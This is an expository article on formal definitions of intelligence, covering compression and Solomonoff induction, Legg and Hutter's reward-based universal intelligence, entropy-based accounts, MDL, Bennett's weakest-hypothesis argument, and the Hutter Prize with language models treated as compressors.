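# Compression, reinforcement learning and entropy maximisation as formal accounts of intelligence

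## Three proposals for defining intelligence and the mathematics they use

A formal account of intelligence is an attempt to define it mathematically, in a way that applies to people, animals and machines. Psychologists have tested human intelligence since Alfred Binet devised the first modern test in 1905. But their scores rank a person against other people, which means little for a machine with different senses, a different speed and no childhood development. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists have looked for a more general account, and their work has produced three proposals.

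The compression proposal defines intelligence as the ability to find short programs that explain data. It goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction and Andrei Kolmogorov's measure of complexity. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) traces its history from that work to the Hutter Prize, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched in 2006 for whoever could compress a file of Wikipedia text the most. The reward proposal defines intelligence as the ability to learn to obtain reward across many environments, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is its best-known statement. The entropy proposal defines intelligent behaviour as keeping as many futures open as possible. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) gave this idea its mathematical form, and Alexander Wissner-Gross described it to the news service Inside Science as "trying to capture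 as many future histories as possible".

### Four things a formal account can be

Arguments about these proposals often go wrong because a "formal account" can be any of four things. It can be a definition of the word "intelligence", a measuring scale that gives each system a number, a training objective that a learning algorithm tries to maximise or minimise, or an explanation of how intelligence arises.

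Success in one role does not carry over to the others. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, and that pressure presumably explains much of how clever animals evolved. But the number of offspring would be a poor scale of intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that it might make bacteria the most intelligent life on Earth. IQ tests work tolerably well as a scale for people, but they make a poor objective for an engineer, who can reach a respectable score with special-purpose routines for number sequences and shape patterns that may be close to useless for anything else.

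The three proposals also started out in different roles. Legg and Hutter offer a definition and say that it is not a practical test. Wissner-Gross and Freer offer a thermodynamic model to explain "adaptive behavior", and their paper does not define intelligence. Compression has served in every role, sometimes within a few paragraphs. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats compression as an objective when it describes modern AI as mostly the product of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pachocki then treats it as a scale, proposing that rival developers compare their models by a measure of compression. He justifies this with an explanation, that surprising new capabilities mainly emerge through progress on compression. Jared Kaplan of the rival company Anthropic replied, according to IT之家's *Anthropic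 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, that later training can greatly raise a model's capability without changing this measure. His objection is to compression as a scale, and someone could accept it while still holding that compression explains where most of the capability came from.

### Criteria for judging an account

No experiment can show that a definition of intelligence is true. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, therefore borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced similar confusion over the word "probability" around 1950. The method, which Carnap called explication, replaces a loose everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use. One replacement can be more satisfactory than another, but none is simply correct. Carnap judged replacements by four criteria, which Chen applies to six definitions of intelligence, including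 reward optimisation and predictive ability.

The most basic criterion is similarity to ordinary usage. Defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would not match what people mean by the word. The fit need not be perfect, though. "Fish" once covered whales and seals, and zoologists gained by adopting a narrower concept that excluded them. Exactness requires wording that allows only one reading. Chen's example of a failure is a dictionary entry that explains intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well", because "understand" needs a definition as much as "intelligence" does. A concept is fruitful if it is useful in laws and predictions, as temperature is in physics. Chen checks for this by asking whether researchers can test for the property at a reasonable cost, and whether a subject that does better in the test also tends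 to do better outside it. Simplicity is the least important criterion, and Carnap used it as a tie-breaker between concepts that do about equally well on the rest.

Judging similarity requires a record of what people mean by "intelligence". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 18 definitions from dictionaries and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual interacting with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They based their own informal definition on these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

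The summary fits most of the definitions on the list, but not all of them. Lewis Terman defines intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. His definition includes neither a goal nor an environment. R. W. Young defines it as the faculty by which a mind perceives order in what had seemed disordered, which is much closer to compression than to success. (One of the 18 entries from AI researchers is Legg and Hutter's own.) So ordinary usage narrows the choice of formal account but does not settle it.

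Carnap's criteria do not include computability, meaning whether any computer program could calculate the quantity. Legg and Hutter include it in their longer list of desirable properties, under the heading "practical", and concede that their own definition lacks it. They defend the definition by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians count an infinite sequence as random when it has no significant regularity of any kind, which nobody can check in full. If they instead defined randomness as passing a fixed set of statistical tests, someone could build a thoroughly regular sequence that passed them all. On this view, one should define the ideal cleanly and then look for better approximations. This defence works for a definition, but a scale or a training objective is no use until somebody can compute at least an approximation. How much computability matters therefore depends on which of the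 four roles an account is meant to fill.

### Code length, and why prediction is compression

The mathematics behind all three proposals starts from counting bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. Suppose a weather station sends one report a day from a place where half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy, an eighth rainy and an eighth snowy. The obvious code uses two bits for each kind of weather: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A better code gives more common weather a shorter codeword: 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream 0110010 into sun, rain, sun, cloud without separators.

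These word lengths follow a general rule given in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which assigns an outcome with probability p a code of log₂(1/p) bits. The logarithm log₂ of a number is how many times one must double 1 to reach it. An outcome with probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one with probability 0.9 gets about 0.15 bits.

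A single outcome cannot be sent in a fraction of a bit, but arithmetic coding can use a fraction of a bit per symbol on average over a long message. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose widths equal the probabilities of the possible first symbols. The sender keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, divides it in the same way for the next symbol, and continues to the end of the message. The width of the final piece equals the probability of the whole message, because each step multiplies the width by the probability of the next symbol. Naming a point inside a piece of width P takes about log₂(1/P) bits, and at most a couple more. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, log₂(1/P) is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the individual symbols, where p is the probability of each symbol.

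The probabilities may come from any predictor and may change after every symbol. The receiver runs an identical copy of the predictor, makes the same cuts and recovers the message. (Strictly, the compressed size also includes the length of the predictor.) The higher the probability the predictor assigns to the symbol that comes next, the shorter the file. A code can also be turned into a predictor. If no codeword is the beginning of another, one can assign probability 2⁻ᴸ to every message whose code is L bits long. Prediction and compression are the same task in this sense. This equivalence is a theorem about code lengths, and it leaves open whether either task amounts to intelligence.

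### Entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average code length when the code is based on the correct probabilities. For the weather station it is ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits a day, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives every outcome the same length. The general formula is H = Σ p log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of an outcome and Σ means "add up over all outcomes". Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely, so it measures how spread out the possibilities are. Wissner-Gross and Freer use it to measure this spread over the whole trajectories that may follow from a state, and they call the result path entropy.

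Now let the sender rely on a forecaster who has the local climate badly wrong.

| Weather | True probability | Cost in bits | Forecaster's probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average per day | | 1.75 | | 2.625 |

The last figure is the cross-entropy, the average code length when the weather follows one set of probabilities and the code follows another. The excess over the entropy, 0.875 bits here, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average of log p − log q, where p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the forecaster's. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Cross-entropy is therefore entropy plus a penalty for using the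 wrong probabilities, and no forecaster can bring it below the entropy.

Perplexity converts cross-entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely options. It is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so a forecaster who averages 2 bits a day has a perplexity of 4. The true probabilities above give a perplexity of about 3.4, and the bad forecaster's give about 6.2.

Like the weather forecaster, a language model assigns a probability to every possible outcome, in this case the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the cross-entropy per token on text outside its training data. Developers often use natural logarithms, and multiplying by about 1.44 converts the result to bits. OpenAI lists a difficulty with its own proposal: the loss cannot reach zero because text is not wholly predictable, and nobody knows the entropy term for real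 text, which sets the minimum loss.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer. It is a property of that particular string, whereas entropy is a property of a source with stated probabilities. A Python program of eighteen characters, or 144 bits, can print a million alternating digits, 010101 and so on. For a million coin flips written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly no program is appreciably shorter than one that quotes the whole string, so K is about a million bits.

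The "almost certainly" rests on a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Data that can be compressed have a pattern, though it may not show up in simple statistics. The first million decimal digits of π look random judging by digit frequencies alone, yet a short program prints them all.

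Legg and Hutter explain that one universal computer can simulate another using a fixed translation program, so changing computers adds at most the length of that program to K, whatever the string. This change is usually small relative to K for a string of a million bits, but it can make up most of K for a string of twenty bits.

K is also uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for x requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether those still running will ever stop. Finding a shorter program lowers an estimate of K, but it is rarely possible to prove that no shorter one exists. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* gives this as the reason for working with entropy instead. For data from a source whose probabilities a short program can calculate, the expected value of K is close to the entropy, so the substitution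 is reasonable on average. Solomonoff used program length as a guide to belief, giving a hypothesis whose program is L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, a scheme now known as the universal prior.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the uncertainty about X before learning Y, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Swapping X and Y gives the same value.

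In an example from *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), an agent sees two independent random bits in each round. One of them, z, determines the right action, and the other, n, is irrelevant. An agent that stores z carries 1 bit of information about z, because z has an entropy of 1 bit and the agent's memory removes all of that uncertainty. An agent that stores both bits carries the same 1 bit about z but uses twice the memory. An agent that stores only n carries 0 bits about z, though it uses as much memory as the agent that stores only z. Mutual information thus distinguishes information that is relevant to the task from information that only takes up memory. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani define an agent's empowerment as the highest mutual information it could achieve between its actions and its later sensor readings.

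### Agents, rewards and policies

The reward proposal concerns an agent that acts, whereas everything so far concerns describing data. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. In its standard framework, an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent chooses again.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is $1 or nothing, and the observation is how the coins fell. If the coins are fair, guessing one head wins half the time, and guessing either zero or two wins a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two wins 81% of rounds and guessing one wins only 18%. The agent's policy is its rule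 for choosing an action, or probabilities over actions, based on the history so far. "Always guess one" is a policy. Another is "keep a tally and switch if the coins look biased", which earns only slightly less than the first when the coins are fair and much more when they are biased.

The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. An agent that learns to maximise expected return is looking for the policy with the highest average return, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

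Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the discount factor, γ. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that earns 0.9 in every round from the start, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in each round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 they are 900 and 936. If γ is 0.95 and the first round is not discounted, the quick agent's return over an unlimited future is 18 and the explorer's is about 4. If γ is 0.999, the quick agent's return is 900 and the explorer's is about 938. A ranking based on a single environment and a single discount therefore applies only to that case. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a sum of an agent's expected returns over every computable environment, with more weight on environments of lower Kolmogorov complexity.

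## Solomonoff's predictor and the search for short programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published the oldest version of the compression proposal, a method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. An obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, records that he thought of measuring complexity by program length before Kolmogorov did, while looking for a theory of inductive reasoning. Kolmogorov came to the idea through his work on information theory and randomness.

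Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis in light of data, but it does not supply the starting probability it needs for each hypothesis, called a prior. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) traces Solomonoff's solution to two old principles. Epicurus held that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the data. William of Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff's universal prior combines them by giving some weight to every program and more weight to shorter ones.

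### How the predictor works

Solomonoff's predictor uses a fixed universal computer and data written as 0s and 1s. Every program whose output begins with the data so far gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. The predicted probability of a 1 is the total weight of the programs that print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of those that print either a 0 or a 1 next.

A program's weight is the probability of typing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit, which is 2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits. Hutter and colleagues use the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Coin flips would produce that string directly with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, but they are far more likely to produce a short program that prints it.

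Suppose the data are 0101010. A 10-bit program prints alternating digits forever, and a 16-bit program prints seven alternating digits and then only zeros. (The lengths are invented, since they depend on the computer.) Both programs fit the data. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/65,536, a ratio of 64 to 1. The shorter program prints a 1 next and the longer one prints a 0, so if these were the only two candidates, the pattern would continue with probability 64/65, or about 98.5%. If the next digit were a 0, the shorter program would no longer fit the data and the longer one would hold all the remaining weight.

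The full sum has infinitely many terms, including programs that break the pattern at each possible later point. A program that switches to zeros after digit 7,341 needs about 13 bits to specify that number. As the run gets longer, a program that breaks the pattern at the next digit therefore tends to need more bits, and confidence in the pattern grows. Round numbers such as a million are partial exceptions because they have short descriptions. Programs may also specify probabilities, so the method covers partly random data.

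### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor makes only a finite amount of error in total. Suppose that a source μ generates the sequence, and that some program can calculate the probability μ gives to each next symbol. At every step, take the difference between the predictor's probability of a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected sum of these squares, over an endless sequence, is at most

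K(μ) × (ln 2)/2,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the limit for a 100-bit source is about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is below 3,500, however long the sequence runs. The theorem does not fix when those errors occur. For a sequence with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit on outright mistakes of about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates it, or 140 mistakes for a 100-bit program.

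The proof starts from the fact that the true source is one of the hypotheses in the sum, with a weight of about 2 to the power of −K(μ). The predictor therefore gives any data at least that fraction of the probability that the true source gives them. Encoding the data with the predictor thus takes at most K(μ) bits more than encoding them with the true source, however long the data are. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets out the next step, which splits this total excess into one Kullback–Leibler divergence for each prediction. With natural logarithms, the excess is at most K(μ) × ln 2, and each divergence is at least twice the squared error at that step, so the total squared error is at most half of K(μ) × ln 2.

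*Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) describes a case that seems to contradict the theorem but is consistent with it. A system answers algebra questions until it rarely errs, and is then asked about linguistics. It will surely do badly for a while. The theorem allows for this because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers only algebra, so K(μ) and the permitted error were larger from the start.

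### Minimum description length

Statisticians who want to apply the idea use a computable relative of it, the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. As *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) puts it, the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of them. In the simplest version the description has two parts, and the statistician minimises

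L(H) + L(D|H),

the bits needed to state a hypothesis plus the bits needed to write the data with its help. The hypotheses come from a limited family that the statistician chooses in advance, which is why the calculation is possible.

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses a family of nine codes for coin tosses, one for each probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.9. Naming one of the nine takes about 3.2 bits. If a coin lands heads 80 times in 100, the code for 0.8 needs about 72.2 bits for the tosses, which makes the total 75.4. Treating the coin as fair takes 100 bits, so MDL selects the biased coin. If the coin lands heads 8 times in 10, the totals are 10.4 bits and 10 bits, and MDL selects the fair coin. The proportion of heads is the same, but over ten tosses the code for 0.8 saves only about 2.8 bits, less than the 3.2 needed to specify the extra parameter.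 *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a more refined code, called normalised maximum likelihood, that covers a whole family and minimises the largest possible excess in length over whichever member fits best in hindsight.

There are few short rules, so one that would fail on new data is unlikely to fit the old data by luck. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. For k = 20, that is about a million rules. A rule that is wrong in a tenth of cases has a chance of 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion, of getting 200 independent examples right. The chance that any such rule among the million gets them all right is therefore less than one in a thousand. For 200-bit rules, the same calculation gives no guarantee because there are too many of them.

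This argument works for any language of description, provided the statistician fixes it before seeing the data, but it doesn't guarantee that some short rule will fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes this point about modern compression bounds for neural networks, which are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. That is an assumption about the problem. The argument also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), neural networks' preference for simple features helps them on data like their training data, but it also leads them to rely on shortcuts that fail elsewhere. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them has a short rule that works for photographs taken in fields but fails for a cow on a beach.

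### Why no computer can run the predictor

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable for the same reason as K. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, while criticising Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so a universal predictor has to be uncomputable. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time, always choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. This sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and picking the less likely symbol, but the predictor never gives the next symbol more than even odds.

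Solomonoff was untroubled by this and recommended finding the programs with the largest total weight in the time available. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend the predictor as the best possible inference given infinite computation, and as a baseline for understanding where real systems fall short. They also cite preliminary evidence that neural networks, including language models, have a similar bias towards short programs.

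Sterkenburg replies that approximations lose the property that made the ideal attractive. Longer calculations eventually converge on the predictor's probabilities, but they can move away from them in the meantime, and nobody can tell how close they are. Making a prediction requires stopping the calculation at some point, and if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds a similar loss, in that an approximation can keep its average performance across tasks while doing much worse on particular ones. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* offers a more hopeful result, deriving efficient sequence prediction from the assumption that one can feasibly estimate a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity.

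Uncomputability therefore matters most when people describe a working system as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, because the convergence theorem does not apply to that system.

### The choice of computer

Changing the universal computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a fixed program that translates between the two computers. This is the invariance theorem.

The constant can still reverse a prediction. A second universal computer might have a 5-bit instruction for "alternate for seven digits, then print zeros" but need 12 bits for "alternate forever". After 0101010, the weights would be 128 to 1 in favour of a 0. One more digit might correct that mistake, but another designer could have built in a break at the eighth digit, or the eightieth. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable choice of computer can give a universal prior any distribution over sequences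 of any fixed length. Sterkenburg writes that if the two computers are chosen after the sequence, the difference in its complexity between them "can be literally anything".

With enough data, the choice of computer stops mattering, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the predictor succeeds in the long run even on terrible machines. But this may take a very large amount of data. If moving to another computer adds 1,000 bits to the description of the source, the limit on total squared error rises by about 347. The total over 100 predictions cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

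Solomonoff saw the choice of computer as useful because a researcher who already knows something about a subject can give the relevant concepts short names, which shortens the description of the true source and reduces the error. Ebtekar and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They give the computer access to a store of everything the learner already has, such as its files, its software and a copy of the web, and call the combination an "information vantage point". The length of a description then depends on what is in the store. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of bits to write out, but a learner with a copy in its store can refer to it in a few words.

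The theorem limits how many more bits this predictor uses to encode the data than a rival does. Up to a small constant, the excess is at most the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the store. A rival that uses 500 fewer bits must have about 500 bits of such information in its code. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create this information from nothing. A program containing next year's football results would beat the predictor, but nobody has the information needed to write it.

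It would be wrong to read this as restoring a single objective measure of simplicity.

Two learners with different stores can disagree about the same short sequence without either making a mistake. This is acceptable in a theory of prediction, but it makes it harder to compare all agents on one scale.

The predictor's success may also owe little to its preference for short programs. The proof of the convergence theorem works for any set of weights that gives the true source a positive weight w, and the limit becomes ½ ln(1/w). Sterkenburg concludes that the predictor is reliable because it includes every computable source, and that Ockham's razor adds nothing clear to this explanation. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) likewise identifies the theory's real assumption as "effectiveness", roughly that the source is computable. The weights of infinitely many programs must add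 up to no more than 1, so all but a few must be tiny, and some ranking of programs is unavoidable. A defender can argue that length on a familiar computer is a natural ranking, but this is an argument from convenience, and the theorem does not require that ranking.

### Bennett's case for the weakest hypothesis

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) that a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still fitting the examples, rather than the shortest one. Length is a poor guide to how much a hypothesis rules out. For example, "All things are blue crabs" is a short sentence, but it rules out nearly everything.

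In Bennett's formalism, a hypothesis is a set of basic facts from a finite vocabulary. Its length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of possible statements that contain all of them. In an example with eleven basic facts and six possible statements, two hypotheses fit the known cases: the single fact z, which appears in two statements, and the pair j and k, which appear together in four. MDL selects z, the shorter hypothesis, while Bennett's rule selects the pair because it is weaker. A hypothesis that allowed everything would not qualify, since a valid hypothesis has to pick out exactly the right answers in the known cases.

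The proof that weakness is best assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett counts the larger tasks that the known examples might belong to, treating each task as a selection from the outcomes not yet covered. If there are n such outcomes and a hypothesis allows m of them, it generalises to 2ᵐ of the 2ⁿ possible tasks, so allowing one more outcome doubles the count.

Bennett tested the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each task consisted of sixteen strings, each with four input bits followed by four output bits. The program saw some of the strings, formed both the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them, and used each hypothesis to fill in a missing bit in all sixteen. A trial counted as a success only if the program reproduced all sixteen strings.

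| Task | Examples seen | Success with weakest hypothesis | Success with shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett reports that the weakest hypothesis generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest. Both ends of that range come from the trials with six examples, where neither hypothesis generalised often. The difference for addition is well within the margin of error, and the fivefold difference for multiplication compares 5% with 1% in at most 256 trials, so the shortest hypothesis succeeded only two or three times. The results with ten and fourteen examples are more reliable, and in those trials the weakest hypothesis generalised about two to three times as often as the shortest.

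Defenders of Solomonoff can reply that Bennett measures length by counting facts in a particular logical vocabulary, whereas Solomonoff measures it by programs on a universal computer. They can also reply that Solomonoff's predictor weighs the predictions of multiple hypotheses instead of choosing one, so it would keep both candidates in the example with eleven facts.

The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is more contentious. Ebtekar and colleagues show how much can depend on such assumptions with an example. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, sends 0 to 0, but f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits just as well and sends 0 to 9. If all functions are equally likely, so are all nineteen possible values of f(0), and no rule for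 choosing hypotheses can beat chance. Bennett's advantage therefore presumably comes from the way the formalism builds tasks out of a vocabulary, which is itself an assumption about the world. Bennett accepts that other rules can do better on selected tasks.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) explains why short hypotheses often do generalise. Bennett points out that with an unlimited vocabulary, every hypothesis could have a one-word name, so length would carry no information. Real vocabularies are finite, and evolution and engineers tend to give short names to widely useful, weak constraints. Shortness and generalisation are therefore correlated, but neither causes the other. Bennett compares this to the way people collected by an ambulance are more likely to die, but only because serious injury leads to both.

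On this point Bennett is closer to Ebtekar and colleagues than the titles suggest, because neither believes that simplicity can be measured independently of language. Ebtekar and colleagues treat the learner's language as part of its background knowledge, while Bennett tries to explain why useful languages have the short words they do. Experiments on sets of sixteen strings show that the shortest hypothesis is not always the best choice, but they are too small to show which rule would work better for a learner facing ordinary data.

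### Whether a compressor can choose its data or act

A compressor works on data that someone else has supplied, and once it has a short program it has no reason to do anything with it. *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay submitted to the forum LessWrong, develops this into a case against the whole proposal. (The site rejected it automatically because the author had used AI to polish the writing, so its arguments have to stand on their own merits.)

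Two of the essay's examples are of compact but unintelligent things. A crystal's lattice has a very short description. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that answers every remark by looking it up in an enormous table. Replacing the table with a short program that gave the same answers would save memory, but it would hardly make the machine intelligent. These examples count against the claim that a short description is enough for intelligence. The compression proposal, however, is about finding short programs for varied data, which neither the crystal nor Blockhead can do. The essay replies that flexible search is not compression. That is fair, but a defender can include the search in the definition and still hold that it should look for short programs.

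The biblical story of Solomon is harder to explain as compression. Two women claim the same child and give equivalent testimony, so compressing it cannot identify the mother. Solomon's intelligence lies in producing new data. He proposes cutting the child in two, and the women's reactions show which of them is the mother.

Defenders answer that an agent uses prediction to make decisions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with a patient whose medical test indicates a 10% chance of cancer. Missing a cancer has a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.1 if the doctor assumes there is no cancer and 0.009 if the doctor assumes there is, so the doctor should act as if the patient has cancer even though that is probably false. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter combines Solomonoff's predictor with decision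 theory to define the ideal agent AIXI. Such an agent would have a reason to run Solomon's test whenever it expected the answer to lead to more reward.

This answer explains how a predictor can guide action, but the goals still have to come from somewhere else. If treating a healthy patient had a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.01, the expected loss of treatment would be 0.18, and the doctor should withhold treatment. The prediction is 10% in both cases, and further compression would not show which losses are right. An engineer could reward an agent for improving its own compression, which would give it a motive to seek out data it can learn from, but that motive would still come from a reward.

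## Language models as compressors

If intelligence is the ability to find short programs that explain data, then systems that compress better should be more capable. Marcus Hutter started a contest based on this premise in 2006, and researchers have since tested the premise on language models.

### The Hutter Prize

Entrants to the Hutter Prize try to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006, without losing any data. An entrant who beats the record by some percentage wins that percentage of €500,000, and the minimum improvement is 1%.

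The Hutter Prize rules add the size of the programs to the size of the compressed data, because otherwise an entrant could hide all of enwik9 inside the decompressor. The score is therefore an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity. The programs must also run without a graphics processor, in at most 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours.

The latest winner listed on the Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is fx2-cmix, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll submitted in September 2024 with a total of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. The record may not last. In *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, Bowery (2026), one of the organisers, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries, and at least one newer submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on fx2-cmix.

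The record holder, *fx2-cmix*, uses context mixing rather than a large language model. Many small predictors each estimate the next bit from a different part of the preceding text, and a mixer learns during the run how much weight to give each one. Arithmetic coding then uses the combined probabilities to encode the text. According to the *fx2-cmix* documentation, the main changes from the previous winner include new language processing, a dictionary transform and a new order for the Wikipedia articles.

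Hutter argues that good compression needs understanding. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* FAQ illustrates this with a passage about web documents from which he removed twelve words. A program that only matches patterns might guess that the gaps before "documents" are "HTML" and "XML", because both appeared earlier. A reader of English can also fill in "represented", and an expert in markup languages can supply "attribute values". Each kind of knowledge raises the probability assigned to the right word and so shortens the code.

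The example shows that understanding helps compression, but a compressed file can also get shorter for other reasons. For instance, putting the articles in enwik9 in a better order shortens the compressed file, but that order is no use for any other text. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are overfit to the file, and asks whether a system that does better is more intelligent. Hutter replies that most progress will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, and that these will compress other texts well too.

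*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that counting program size towards the score on a file of only 1 GB excludes the large models behind recent progress in AI, and that the contest has had almost no visible influence on the field in twenty years. It proposes that entrants instead predict future edits to Wikipedia, so that they can't hide the answers in their programs. They would have a fixed amount of computing power and be rewarded only for improving on the current champion's forecasts.

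A neural network can avoid most of the charge for size by training while it compresses. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks, which take little code to describe. Both train their copy on each stretch of text before moving to the next, so the receiver rebuilds the network's weights (its learned numbers) and the sender never has to transmit them. Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, ranks programs on the same file without the prize's hardware limits. First place belongs to nncp, which uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its total is 107,261,318 bytes, against 110,351,665 for fx2-cmix. (Mahoney does not count the compressor, so the figure for fx2-cmix is slightly lower than in the prize.)

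### How a language model compresses text

Most experiments use a trained language model and assume that the sender and receiver both have a copy. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the four-letter message AIXI. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the sender narrows the interval from 0–1 to 0–0.45. Every number in that range is below one half, so its first binary digit is 0, and the sender can already transmit that bit. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, and the interval shrinks to 0.09–0.36. This contains numbers on both sides of one quarter, so the sender cannot choose the next bit yet. The seven bits 0101010 are enough to identify the whole message.

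The receiver decodes the number with an identical copy of the model. Both copies must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because a tiny discrepancy could put the number on the wrong side of a boundary and garble the rest of the message.

A real language model does the same with tokens instead of letters, so pretraining, which lowers its loss, also shortens its codes.

### Images, speech and the size of the model

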